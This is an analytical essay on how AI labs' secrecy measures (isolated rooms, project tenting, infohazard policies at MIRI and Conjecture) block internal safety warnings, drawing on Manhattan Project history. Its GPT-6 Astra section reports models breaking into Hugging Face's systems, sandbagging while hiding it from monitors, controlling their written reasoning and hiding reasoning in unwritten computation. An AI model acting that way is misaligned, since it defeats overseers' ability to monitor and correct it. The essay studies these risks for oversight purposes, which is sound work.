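Some of those signs resemble the behavior of someone trying to give a warning. The government guidance notes that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". An employee who keeps raising the same safety problem with a reluctant manager may fit that description.

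Suppose a company of 2,000 people has one thief and 50 employees who have pressed a safety complaint in the past year. Its monitoring software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief, and it flags 2% of ordinary staff and 30% of the complainers, whose arguments with managers raise their scores. On average it flags about 55 people, 15 of them complainers. The complainers make up 2.5% of the staff but 27% of the suspects, and their colleagues may well notice who gets investigated. This could create a chilling effect, in which people hold back speech that the rules permit because they fear punishment or can't tell what is allowed.

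The danger is greatest if the company reads staff messages to look for discontent. A less harmful way to protect the weights is to log every attempt to access them, which is feasible because they are stored in a few known places. The company can review those logs without reading what employees write to each other. The logs contain little about motives, and a security team worried about foreign spies will want to know more. The team has a reasonable case for closely watching the few people who handle the weights, but a much weaker one for watching everyone who might have a warning to give.

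### Rooms that few colleagues can enter

Under the draft standard, staff can reach the isolated network only from "Red Zones", soundproofed rooms that normally have no windows. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls in these rooms.

A researcher in such a room who sees something odd can't send a screenshot to a colleague in the ordinary office. The researcher has to go out and describe it from memory, as the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment had to do with their facts. The colleague could come in with an escort, but may see no reason to until the description makes the problem sound important. Outside evaluators who work inside the company would face the same obstacle. Repairs may also take longer, because at SL5 RAND would forbid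 engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

How much the isolated network harms communication depends on who works on it. Thiergart and colleagues allow the network to link offices in different cities, so if most technical staff work on it, they can write to each other there as freely as the company lets them. Communication would then suffer most between them and people outside the network, such as lawyers and product managers, who may have the authority to delay a release. A lab could reduce this harm by appointing someone to carry short written warnings out of the rooms on the day they arise.

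A lab may also need fewer of these restrictions if it only wants to protect weights. The draft standard lets the building rules depend on whether the lab is guarding just the weights and their encryption keys, or is also worried about sabotage and the theft of research methods. Soundproofing is more useful for protecting research methods, because a terabyte of weights is too much to read aloud, though it can also keep an eavesdropper from learning a password.

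## Algorithmic and commercial secrets

Some of a lab's best training methods are simple enough to reveal in casual conversation, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent. Once a rival learns a method, the lab can't undo the leak as it could by changing a stolen password. To protect a method, the lab has to limit how many people know it, which leads to need-to-know rules.

A security officer can count the names that come off the list, but nobody can count the warnings that those people would have given.

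ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* relays reports that hackers got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology, and stole details of its design. They apparently didn't get any training data or algorithms. Such a forum is useful both to spies and for safety because people from different teams talk there about what they are doing.

Commercial plans usually cause less trouble, because a company can tell its safety testers the launch date without telling them the price. Testers need the date because without it they may schedule tests for after the launch. Sharing only what testers need is harder when a commercial secret is also a technical one, such as a new design that makes a model cheaper to run.

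### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company restricted access to its projects through a system called "tenting". Only people the company had "read in" to a project, meaning formally given access, could see its code and data or join conversations about it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the report.

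One tented project was the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Staff working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the restrictions separated even senior staff from one another.

"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times about OpenAI. An all-or-nothing tent is a poor design even for security, because when someone outside needs one fact about the project, the company must either reveal the whole project, which increases the risk of a leak, or refuse, which may mean missing a warning. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to others. That is closer to the summary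 that Dr. Chen received in RAND's example, though someone still has to decide what each person needs.

The reports connect the clampdown with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But tenting can't prevent distillation, because a rival can collect answers from a public product. OpenAI had tented o1 before DeepSeek's model came out, so the rival release can at most have sped up an existing policy. City AM reports that OpenAI denied it was responding to any specific breach.

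According to these accounts, the tents slowed work and frustrated some teams. None of them describes a safety warning that failed to get through, perhaps because none did or because nobody outside a tent knew enough to raise one.

### How much an employee learns

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate how much staff at frontier AI companies know that outsiders don't. They guess that the information someone gets from working at one is about as useful as knowing now what a well-connected outside researcher will know in 2.5 months. This is close to the median answer of the company staff they asked.

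They also think a technical employee closes more than half the gap in knowledge between such an outsider and the company's chief executive. Compartmentalization accounts for some of the remaining gap. These are informal guesses, but they suggest that most technical staff can still see a good deal of what their company is doing.

Buck and Anders consider information about how companies train their models to behave well, which problems come up, and how staff respond to be the most important for safety, and information about new algorithms and model designs the least. They think none of the publicly known design changes since OpenAI's GPT-1 matter for understanding whether a model will have the goals its developer intended. If they are right, a lab could keep most of its algorithmic secrets compartmentalized and lose few safety warnings.

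But they limit this claim to designs like today's and list exceptions, including the training behind o1, which used trial and error to improve how a model reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, and the technique has proved very important for both capabilities and safety. When a lab puts a new method in a tent, it may not yet know whether the method is another exception.

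Buck and Anders expect the insiders' advantage to shrink while companies race to release their models. The advantage could grow again if one company pulled far ahead and no longer needed to release anything quickly. Companies might then be most secretive when outsiders most needed to know what they were doing.

### Stolen methods and a lost lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed earlier that year, argued for much tighter secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he complains that labs compare their security with that of ordinary start-ups when they should prepare for the full force of Chinese intelligence. He argues that labs need better security now, even if better models will soon make today's weights obsolete, because researchers are already working out the methods for far more capable models and a thief could steal those methods.

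Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halve the computing power needed to build an equally good model every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year behind would need about 2.8 times as much computing power (2^1.5). Stealing a year's worth of methods would remove that handicap.

Aschenbrenner's argument is partly about safety. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, American safety efforts would be mostly irrelevant if someone else stole the weights of a highly capable model. The same reasoning applies to methods, because a thief who builds a model with them doesn't have to adopt the victim's precautions. A lead also gives a company time to stop and investigate a warning, which it may feel it doesn't have if a rival is a month behind.

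One objection is that leads may depend less on secrets than Aschenbrenner supposes. Buck and Anders point out that models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the best closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. But they caution that many of those developers probably trained on the answers of closed models, so the developers' own methods may be further behind than their models are.

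Another objection is that tents may not stop the spies they are meant to keep out. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, describes talking to security experts at major labs. They assumed that China's Communist Party had probably already penetrated their companies and could take whatever it really wanted. The labs avoided measures that might work because such measures would slow the labs down. If the experts were right, a moderately strict tent could keep information from honest colleagues but not from the main adversary.

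Aschenbrenner could answer that labs should compartmentalize more strictly, and that even a successful spy learns less at a company that compartmentalizes. That is a good reason to restrict access to the few methods that are both very valuable and hard for a rival to rediscover, but a much weaker one for methods that someone else will probably publish within a year.

### Who checks the safety argument

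Kokotajlo worries more about too much secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), he argues that if a company secretly builds AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, few qualified people can check its reasons for thinking the system is safe. He also argues that secrecy would help a small group gain too much power.

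Tents make the group of checkers smaller still. Suppose a lab employs 60 people who could find a flaw in its safety argument, but lets only eight of them into the tent. Those eight work to the same deadline, probably under the same manager, and may well have had similar training. As in the worked example, people who share blind spots add less protection than the same number of people who don't, so a few outsiders could add more than another eight employees.

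Critics of openness reply that announcing a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to agree, but came to believe that rivals would be racing about as hard as they could anyway. Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out regardless, and notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This second argument is more convincing for foreign governments than for other American companies, which are presumably worse at spying on each other than the Soviets were, and so might learn a lot from an announcement that a particular approach works.

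Aschenbrenner mainly wants to keep methods secret, while Kokotajlo wants more people to know what a system can do and why its developer thinks it is safe. A company could often publish that information without revealing its methods, but not when its reasons for thinking a model safe depend on how it built the model.

### A secret about how a model thinks

This happened in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The dispute was about the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while working on a problem. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can get only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. Developers can read these notes too, and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat or deceive.

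In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated, relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that collects statements from both sides of the dispute.

On September 1, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. An ordinary model passes each piece of text through its layers of computation once. With recurrent depth, the model sends the text through some of the layers several times without writing anything down in between, so nobody can read the reasoning in the extra passes. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) cites studies in which such models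 matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

The Information said that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI and elsewhere. Critics mostly feared how the technique could be developed further. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", because OpenAI or others could extend the technique until models hardly needed to write anything down.

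About four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on social media that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth here means how much a model can do in sequence before it has to write something down. Pachocki did not say whether Astra used recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same post.

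Even so, that one figure changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, had called the report "very bad if true" and now called the clarification "great news". OpenAI's summary of its secret was useful to outsiders and gave away little about how to build the model, but Pachocki released it only after the leak.

The figure also has limits. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders don't know what number to double, and they can't check the claim. It also applies only to current models. If a model has *L* layers and runs a block of *k* of them *r* times, its depth is

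depth = *L* + (*r* − 1)*k*.

A hypothetical model has 100 layers, 20 of which form the repeated block. Running the block six times gives the model a depth of 200, twice its depth without repetition. Running it 46 times gives a depth of 1,000. The weight file stays the same size, although the company would have to train the model to make good use of the extra passes. A reassuring test result at six passes would be weak evidence about the safety of a successor that uses 46.

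### Why the tests did not settle it

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, doesn't describe the model's design. But the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 61% of the time, Sol 16% and an earlier model, GPT-5.5, 2%. A model that can control its chain of thought on request may also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of it.

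The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar change. Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, at a level the institute rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. It had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

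OpenAI was "quite confident" that design changes had not caused the increase in Astra's control over its written reasoning. It found that this control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also sees no evidence that the looped design caused the increase. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they may need to write down less of their reasoning.

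*Astra is hard to monitor* is more skeptical, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. The table lists the main possible explanations and what an assessor would need in order to test each one.

| Possible cause of the change | What an assessor would need |
|---|---|
| Greater ability in general | Results from versions of different sizes and stages of training, including unreleased ones |
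| Recurrent depth | The number of passes, and a similar model trained without the loop |
| Training that accidentally rewarded discreet notes | The scoring rules, and copies of the model saved during training |
| Training texts that describe how labs monitor models | A search of the training data |
| Test questions that leaked into the training data | A search of the training data |

Almost everything in the right-hand column is an algorithmic secret or close to one. The right response also depends on which explanation is correct. A company can remove a loop or change a scoring rule, but if general ability is the cause, every better model will be harder to monitor, whatever its design.

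Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some design changes do improve a model's ability to reason without notes. This is consistent with the earlier statement, which was about control over the notes and left open whether the loop helped the model reason without them. Outsiders would need details of the design to tell how much it helped.

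OpenAI's best defense is that monitoring matters more than architecture, and that a company can test monitoring directly. In its tests, monitors with access to both Astra's actions and its notes did much better than those with access only to the notes, and a specialized monitor of the first kind caught nearly every attempt in one set of sabotage tests. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test and hide it, monitors usually missed it. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Astra could also make itself look less monitorable on request, which suggests that a misaligned model might distort the tests meant to measure monitoring. If assessors can't fully trust a model's behavior in tests, they have more reason to ask how the company built it.

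### Whom to tell

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to press reports that disclose technical advances, without confirming or denying this one. Achiam argued that publishing the methods behind a frontier model spreads its capabilities faster, so only an extraordinary public interest should justify disclosure. Researchers had published work on looped models for years, but the concern is still serious, because a rival who learns that the best model on the market uses a known technique also learns that the technique works at that scale.

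But the disagreement was about how much to tell the public, and a lab could tell an independent assessor more. Dean Ball, another participant in the debate, wanted independent experts to examine labs' design decisions and give their candid views to the government and the public. He compared the argument on social media to investors guessing at a company's finances because nobody had audited its accounts. An auditor could see the number of passes and report whether the safety argument holds, without publishing the number. The public would still have to trust the auditor's word instead of the company's.

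In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked what steps the company had taken to assess whether changes such as "recurrent depth" would affect oversight and record-keeping of its agents' actions and reasoning. He also asked why OpenAI had released a model that it knew was better at evading monitoring. Blumenthal did not ask for the design itself, so OpenAI could answer by listing its tests. But he would need someone who understood the design to judge whether those tests were adequate.

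OpenAI's own monitoring staff face the same difficulty if they aren't allowed to know about the secret work. They would see a model's notes getting shorter and have no way to connect this with a change in its layers. But a company can foresee this connection. In November 2025, ten months before the dispute, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) listed a shift toward unwritten reasoning among four threats to monitoring, and Korbak worked at OpenAI. A standing rule, like the one for training data that resembles a test, could require anyone who changes how much a model computes between written words to tell the monitoring team about the change and its size. The team would rarely need to know how the designers got the change to work, which is the part a rival would most like to steal.

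## Information hazards: when the warning itself is dangerous to spread

Some warnings are harder than news of a design change to share without revealing a secret. If a tester finds that a model will help someone make a weapon, the obvious proof is the conversation in which it did so, and anyone who reads that conversation gets the same help.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts the risks of spreading true information into about 30 kinds. Four of them matter most at an AI lab.

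A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without such details, because someone with the right training who learns that a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Attackers have many options to search through, and a list of what defenders fear most shortens the search. A template hazard comes from presenting something others can imitate, and Bostrom's examples include a bad role model. A saved conversation in which a tester gets a model to help with an attack would also be a template, because a reader could copy the steps without understanding them.

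The feared harm in these cases falls on the public, whereas the theft of a trade secret mainly hurts the company that owns it. The term "information hazard" can cover both, since Bostrom's list includes an "intellectual property hazard" and an "embarrassment hazard", both of which can harm a firm. Some secrets also belong to both groups. A cheaper way to train models is worth money to its owner, and people who fear advanced AI think spreading the method endangers everyone.

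### Splitting a dangerous report

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds a way to word requests that gets past a model's safeguards against biological misuse. A biologist reads the model's answers and judges that they would really help someone with some training. The tester's report has four parts, and different people need different parts.

| Part | Contents | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The safeguard fails on the current model, and a repair is under way | Everyone who builds, tests or releases a product that relies on the safeguard |
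| Severity | The biologist's rating, how often the wording worked, how much skill it took | People who can delay a release or withdraw the model |
| Evidence | The model's answers and the biologist's notes | The biologist, and a second one who checks the rating |
| Method | The wording that got past the safeguard | Engineers who repair the safeguard, and testers who check the repair |

The engineers can work without the biology and the biologists without the wording, and hardly anyone except the tester needs both. A person with only one of them is much less dangerous than a person with the whole report, so need-to-know rules work well for the evidence and the method. They work badly for the finding, because nobody can list in advance every team whose product relies on the safeguard.

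Telling all staff that a safeguard against biological misuse has failed is an attention hazard, because a malicious employee would then know where to look. But staff who don't hear about the failure may launch another product with the same flaw. A company can reasonably tell its staff immediately and the public after it fixes the flaw.

A team that has only the finding may be unable to tell whether its own product has the fault. The engineers can give the team an automated check that tries the wording on the product and reports only a pass or a failure. A manager who doubts the severity rating has a similar problem, so the table includes a second biologist.

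A manager who wants to restrict all four parts of a report like this one has a weak case, but the case is stronger when the finding is itself an idea hazard. If a model produced a kind of attack that nobody had thought of, even a one-line summary might reveal it.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, went furthest in treating its own ideas as possible hazards. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work.

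MIRI was looking for the theory needed to aim very capable AI at chosen goals, and couldn't tell whether that theory would also help people build such AI sooner. Its announcement compares two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds for each number, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed up a computer, so spreading it would be safe. Probability theory was central to discovering modern machine learning, although a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

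The other main reason for MIRI's new policy was to help colleagues think and talk more freely. Researchers had been shying away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they knew nothing would get out. Under the policy, MIRI wrote, they could share an insight internally first and weigh its dangers only before sending it further. On this account, outward secrecy improves the flow of information inside. Similarly, Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, whose members voiced less dissent after it began to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, and whose debate seemed to get worse.

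Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement, describes secrecy between colleagues there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). By her account, researchers were told not even to ask what the others were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Two researchers with related ideas would meet only if the executive saw the relation, which is the usual weakness of need-to-know rules. Taylor also recalls pressure not to write a blog post estimating when human-level AI would arrive, on the grounds that the discussion might bring it closer. She adds that such rules made it hard to talk about the silencing itself.

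Nate Soares, who led MIRI, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt misunderstood on some points. Other people disputed other parts of her account. Readers also argued about the rule itself. Some thought it was self-defeating to keep secrets from the colleagues who understood the danger. Others answered that armies and intelligence agencies do this because even trustworthy people make mistakes.

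MIRI had expected its policy to make it harder to hire, raise funds and get criticism from outside researchers. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the non-public work Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory, and did not mention secrecy as a cause. Outsiders are in a poor position to judge why the work failed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it went, so other researchers can't learn from the failures.

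The complaints continued under later projects. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023) describes his work at MIRI from September 2022. According to *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, one of the points he most wanted people to discuss was how infohazard policies slow research. None of these accounts measures how much research was lost, and the people most hindered by the policies were the most likely to write about them.

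### Conjecture's three tiers

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, wrote a detailed *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area. It explicitly excludes public-relations and reputational hazards.

Every project is secret, private or public. Named individuals may know about a secret project, looser groups about a private one, and anyone about a public one. Each secret project has a document listing who knows about it. Ideally, people outside don't know how many secret projects exist. The chief executive acts as "infohazard coordinator" and has access to all secret projects.

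One reason for such lists is that a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If 30 employees each independently have a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is only 21% (0.95³⁰).

The policy makes it easy to start a secret project and hard to make one public. Anyone can ask for a secret project, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A project becomes public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. If a project has eight members and each is independently 90% likely to agree, there is only a 43% chance that all eight will agree, and the outsiders must still approve.

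At Conjecture, members of a secret project can always take a problem to the coordinator. Before they can tell colleagues on other projects, everyone who knows the secret must agree in writing to share that piece of information. A warning can therefore reach the chief executive quickly but may be held up before it reaches other projects, and the chief executive has to notice which other project it concerns. Conjecture also prefers staff to share secrets aloud rather than in writing when possible. That makes theft harder, but may leave a later reviewer without a record.

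The policy has merits that an AI lab could copy. It rules out dismissing people who raise concerns in good faith, except after a particularly egregious disclosure, and it applies to senior leaders. The whole staff reviews it every quarter. But it sets no end date for individual secrets, so a project stays secret until someone acts to lift the secrecy.

### What labs publish about dangerous tests

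Large labs have a different problem because they sell models to the public and have to explain why those models are safe enough. Their reports on biological tests tend to divide the material roughly as the table does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The card gives the scores but not the plans or the detailed marking scheme, so readers learn the finding and its severity but have to trust the graders about whether a high-scoring plan would have worked.

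OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, lets it redact or summarize its published results to protect either safety or intellectual property. Readers can't tell which reason explains an omission. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly fixes this. Developers may redact the safety documents the law requires, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe the justification as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

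Cybersecurity findings stay dangerous for less time than biological ones. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users install the fix, but no fix makes a recipe for a pathogen harmless. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing the details.

### Safety research that stays inside

Labs also withhold research that would help others make their models safer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown especially wary of papers that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a bad light. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

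The argument against withholding safety research is that other labs keep building stronger models without the protection it offers, and researchers elsewhere spend months rediscovering it. Much of this work probably goes unpublished for innocent reasons, since writing a paper takes time and many results are small. Some of it is hazardous, such as a working method for defeating safeguards. Other work falls in between, such as techniques for supervising models that are better than their supervisors. These techniques can also make the models more useful, so a lab may hesitate to publish them for both safety and commercial reasons.

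Commercial motives are still plausible. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A lab that fears only public misuse should be willing to share a safety technique privately with its rivals, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If it refuses, it is more likely to be protecting its lead.

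### A second judge and an expiry date

All these arrangements let whoever holds the information decide whether it is hazardous, and nobody can dispute the decision without seeing the information. A manager can therefore hide a failed test by labeling it hazardous. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that access to secrets is many insiders' chief source of power. Conjecture's exclusion of reputational hazards is sensible, but the chief executive, whose reputation is most at stake, applies the rule. A company with the right to redact reports by outside evaluators such as METR can abuse the label in the same way.

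A lab can reduce the danger by giving the decision to a second reviewer, who reads the full report and doesn't answer to the manager it embarrasses. The reviewer would ask of each part who outside the company would be hurt if it spread. If nobody would be, that part isn't an information hazard. It may still be commercially sensitive, but that is seldom a reason to keep it from the company's own safety staff.

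The judge also needs a deadline. A company could send the finding and its severity to the affected teams after two days unless the judge agrees to hold them back. Reversing Conjecture's burden of proof makes sense here because a research idea can usually wait, but people may already be using the faulty model.

An expiry date keeps reports from staying restricted after the reason for secrecy has passed. Suppose a lab restricts 40 reports a year. Without expiry dates, it has 200 restricted reports after five years, and few people remember why they were restricted. If each restriction lapses after six months unless the judge renews it, and the judge renews a quarter of them, the number of restricted reports levels off at about 27. For a software flaw, the restriction could end when the flaw is fixed. The restriction on the biological evidence might need to be renewed indefinitely, but restrictions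 on the finding and the severity rarely would. The lab could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each restricted report, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone altered it. Readers could then check that they had the original once the restriction ended.

The second judge is only a partial answer, because people who know enough biology to judge such a report are scarce, and many of them will depend on the lab for pay or access. Each extra reader could also leak the report. If the company tells staff how many restrictions the judge has considered and how many the judge has refused, they can at least notice a worrying record, such as 60 approvals out of 60.

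When even a one-line summary of the finding would reveal a dangerous idea, the company can't safely circulate any version of the warning. The few people who know about it then have to act on it themselves, so at least one of them needs the authority to stop a release.

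## Nuclear weapons programs

The builders of the first atomic bombs also had to handle warnings that were dangerous to spread. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the bombs between 1942 and 1945, relied on scientists who were used to sharing their results freely, and a foreign power badly wanted those results. The project also offers something close to a natural comparison, because the general in charge and the director of the main laboratory disagreed about how much staff should know.

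### Groves's rules and Oppenheimer's

General Leslie Groves had his managers tell workers only what their jobs required. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, huge plants separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, and most workers there did not know what the work was for.

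The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs. According to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he insisted on free communication inside the laboratory and accepted tight controls around it in return. Censors read the mail, residents could seldom leave the area, and the technical buildings stood behind two fences, one inside the other. The laboratory had few internal compartments, and staff could read any document that would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

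In May 1943 Los Alamos started a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves considered it a major security hazard. According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Oppenheimer replied that it would improve security because people who understood the work would see why it had to stay secret. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although the laboratory needed that information.

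Los Alamos and Oak Ridge did such different work that comparing their results would show little about the effects of their secrecy rules. A research laboratory has more use for open discussion than a factory does. But some of the project's troubles arose where the two sets of rules met.

### Uranium on both sides of a wall

Some 30 years later, in *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman described the danger at Oak Ridge, which he had learned about as a young physicist at Los Alamos. He recalled that the chemists at Oak Ridge kept getting their uranium measurements wrong, so Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos asked to go and see what they were doing. The army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally got there, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When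 they said they would, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

The Army officials who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. But they didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting them. Feynman estimated that in water, about a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that would kill the people nearby. Knowing this would have changed the officials' decision about what to tell the plant.

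Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and he found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

A colonel at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. He also warned, as Oppenheimer had suggested before the trip, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning its plants.

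The staff needed to know how to space the boxes, why the solutions needed neutron-absorbing cadmium, and some physics that was elementary at Los Alamos, but not the design of the bomb. Telling them this carried some risk, because anyone who learns that purified uranium can explode may guess what the plant is for. But the colonel could share that much and still keep the design secret, as the head of the recipe team did with Dr. Chen.

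Feynman returned a few months later to review the new design. He couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real fault. Feynman himself called it pure luck, and the whole story rests on his memory and was one he enjoyed telling. It is still plausible that someone who knew the physics had to see the plant, and that the secrecy rules had nearly prevented it.

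### The computing group

Feynman's other well-known story is about young army recruits who ran IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos. They were calculating how explosives would crush the core of a bomb, but nobody had told them, so the numbers on the cards meant nothing to them. Oppenheimer got permission from security for Feynman to explain the project to them. Feynman called the result a "complete transformation." The recruits invented better methods and worked at night without supervision.

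Two historians at Los Alamos have since reviewed the records. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) dates the talk to about March 1945, and *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) gives totals for each year.

| Account | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in nine months | 9 problems in three months |
| Archer | Fewer than 1 a month | 12 problems from April to July 1945 |
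| Lewis | 8 problems from April to December 1944 | 17 problems in all of 1945, including the months before the talk |

The accounts give a later rate of about three problems a month but differ on the earlier one. The machines arrived in April 1944, so eight problems by the end of the year is about 0.9 a month. On those figures, output rose a little more than threefold, while Feynman's figures imply a ninefold rise.

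The timing of the jump in the group's output fits Feynman's explanation. The group began using faster multiplying machines in November 1944, but it completed no problems in March 1945, and its output jumped only after that. Two other things changed during this period. In January the group lost a leader who, according to Feynman, had stopped supervising because he was too absorbed in experimenting with the machines, and the first bomb test was getting close.

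Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, with a different color of card for each. Each problem was a deck of cards that passed from machine to machine, so running one at a time left some machines idle. Lewis credits the recruits with this idea, which required no knowledge of atomic bombs. Learning what the work was for may simply have given them more reason to try.

Near the end of the war they found a way to correct errors without stopping the calculation. An error on one card spread to its neighbors with each cycle, so they reran about ten cards around it while the full deck of 50 kept running, then replaced the damaged cards with the corrected ones.

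Nobody gave a similar talk to the laboratory's other computing group, which used desk calculators. That group stayed busy throughout the war, so people can evidently do good work without knowing its purpose. Lewis has no figures to show whether a talk would have sped up this group too.

Feynman's story is mainly about motivation and speed, but it is also relevant to warnings. The recruits had learned that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy, and someone who knows this has a chance of noticing a result that makes no sense.

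### Objections from inside

Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned on April 26, 1943, shortly before the colloquium began. He believed compartmentalization would cut Los Alamos off from the sites it had to work with, and told Oppenheimer it meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. The danger at Oak Ridge was the sort of problem Condon had predicted, and the colloquium could not have prevented it because Groves's rules kept the plants off its agenda.

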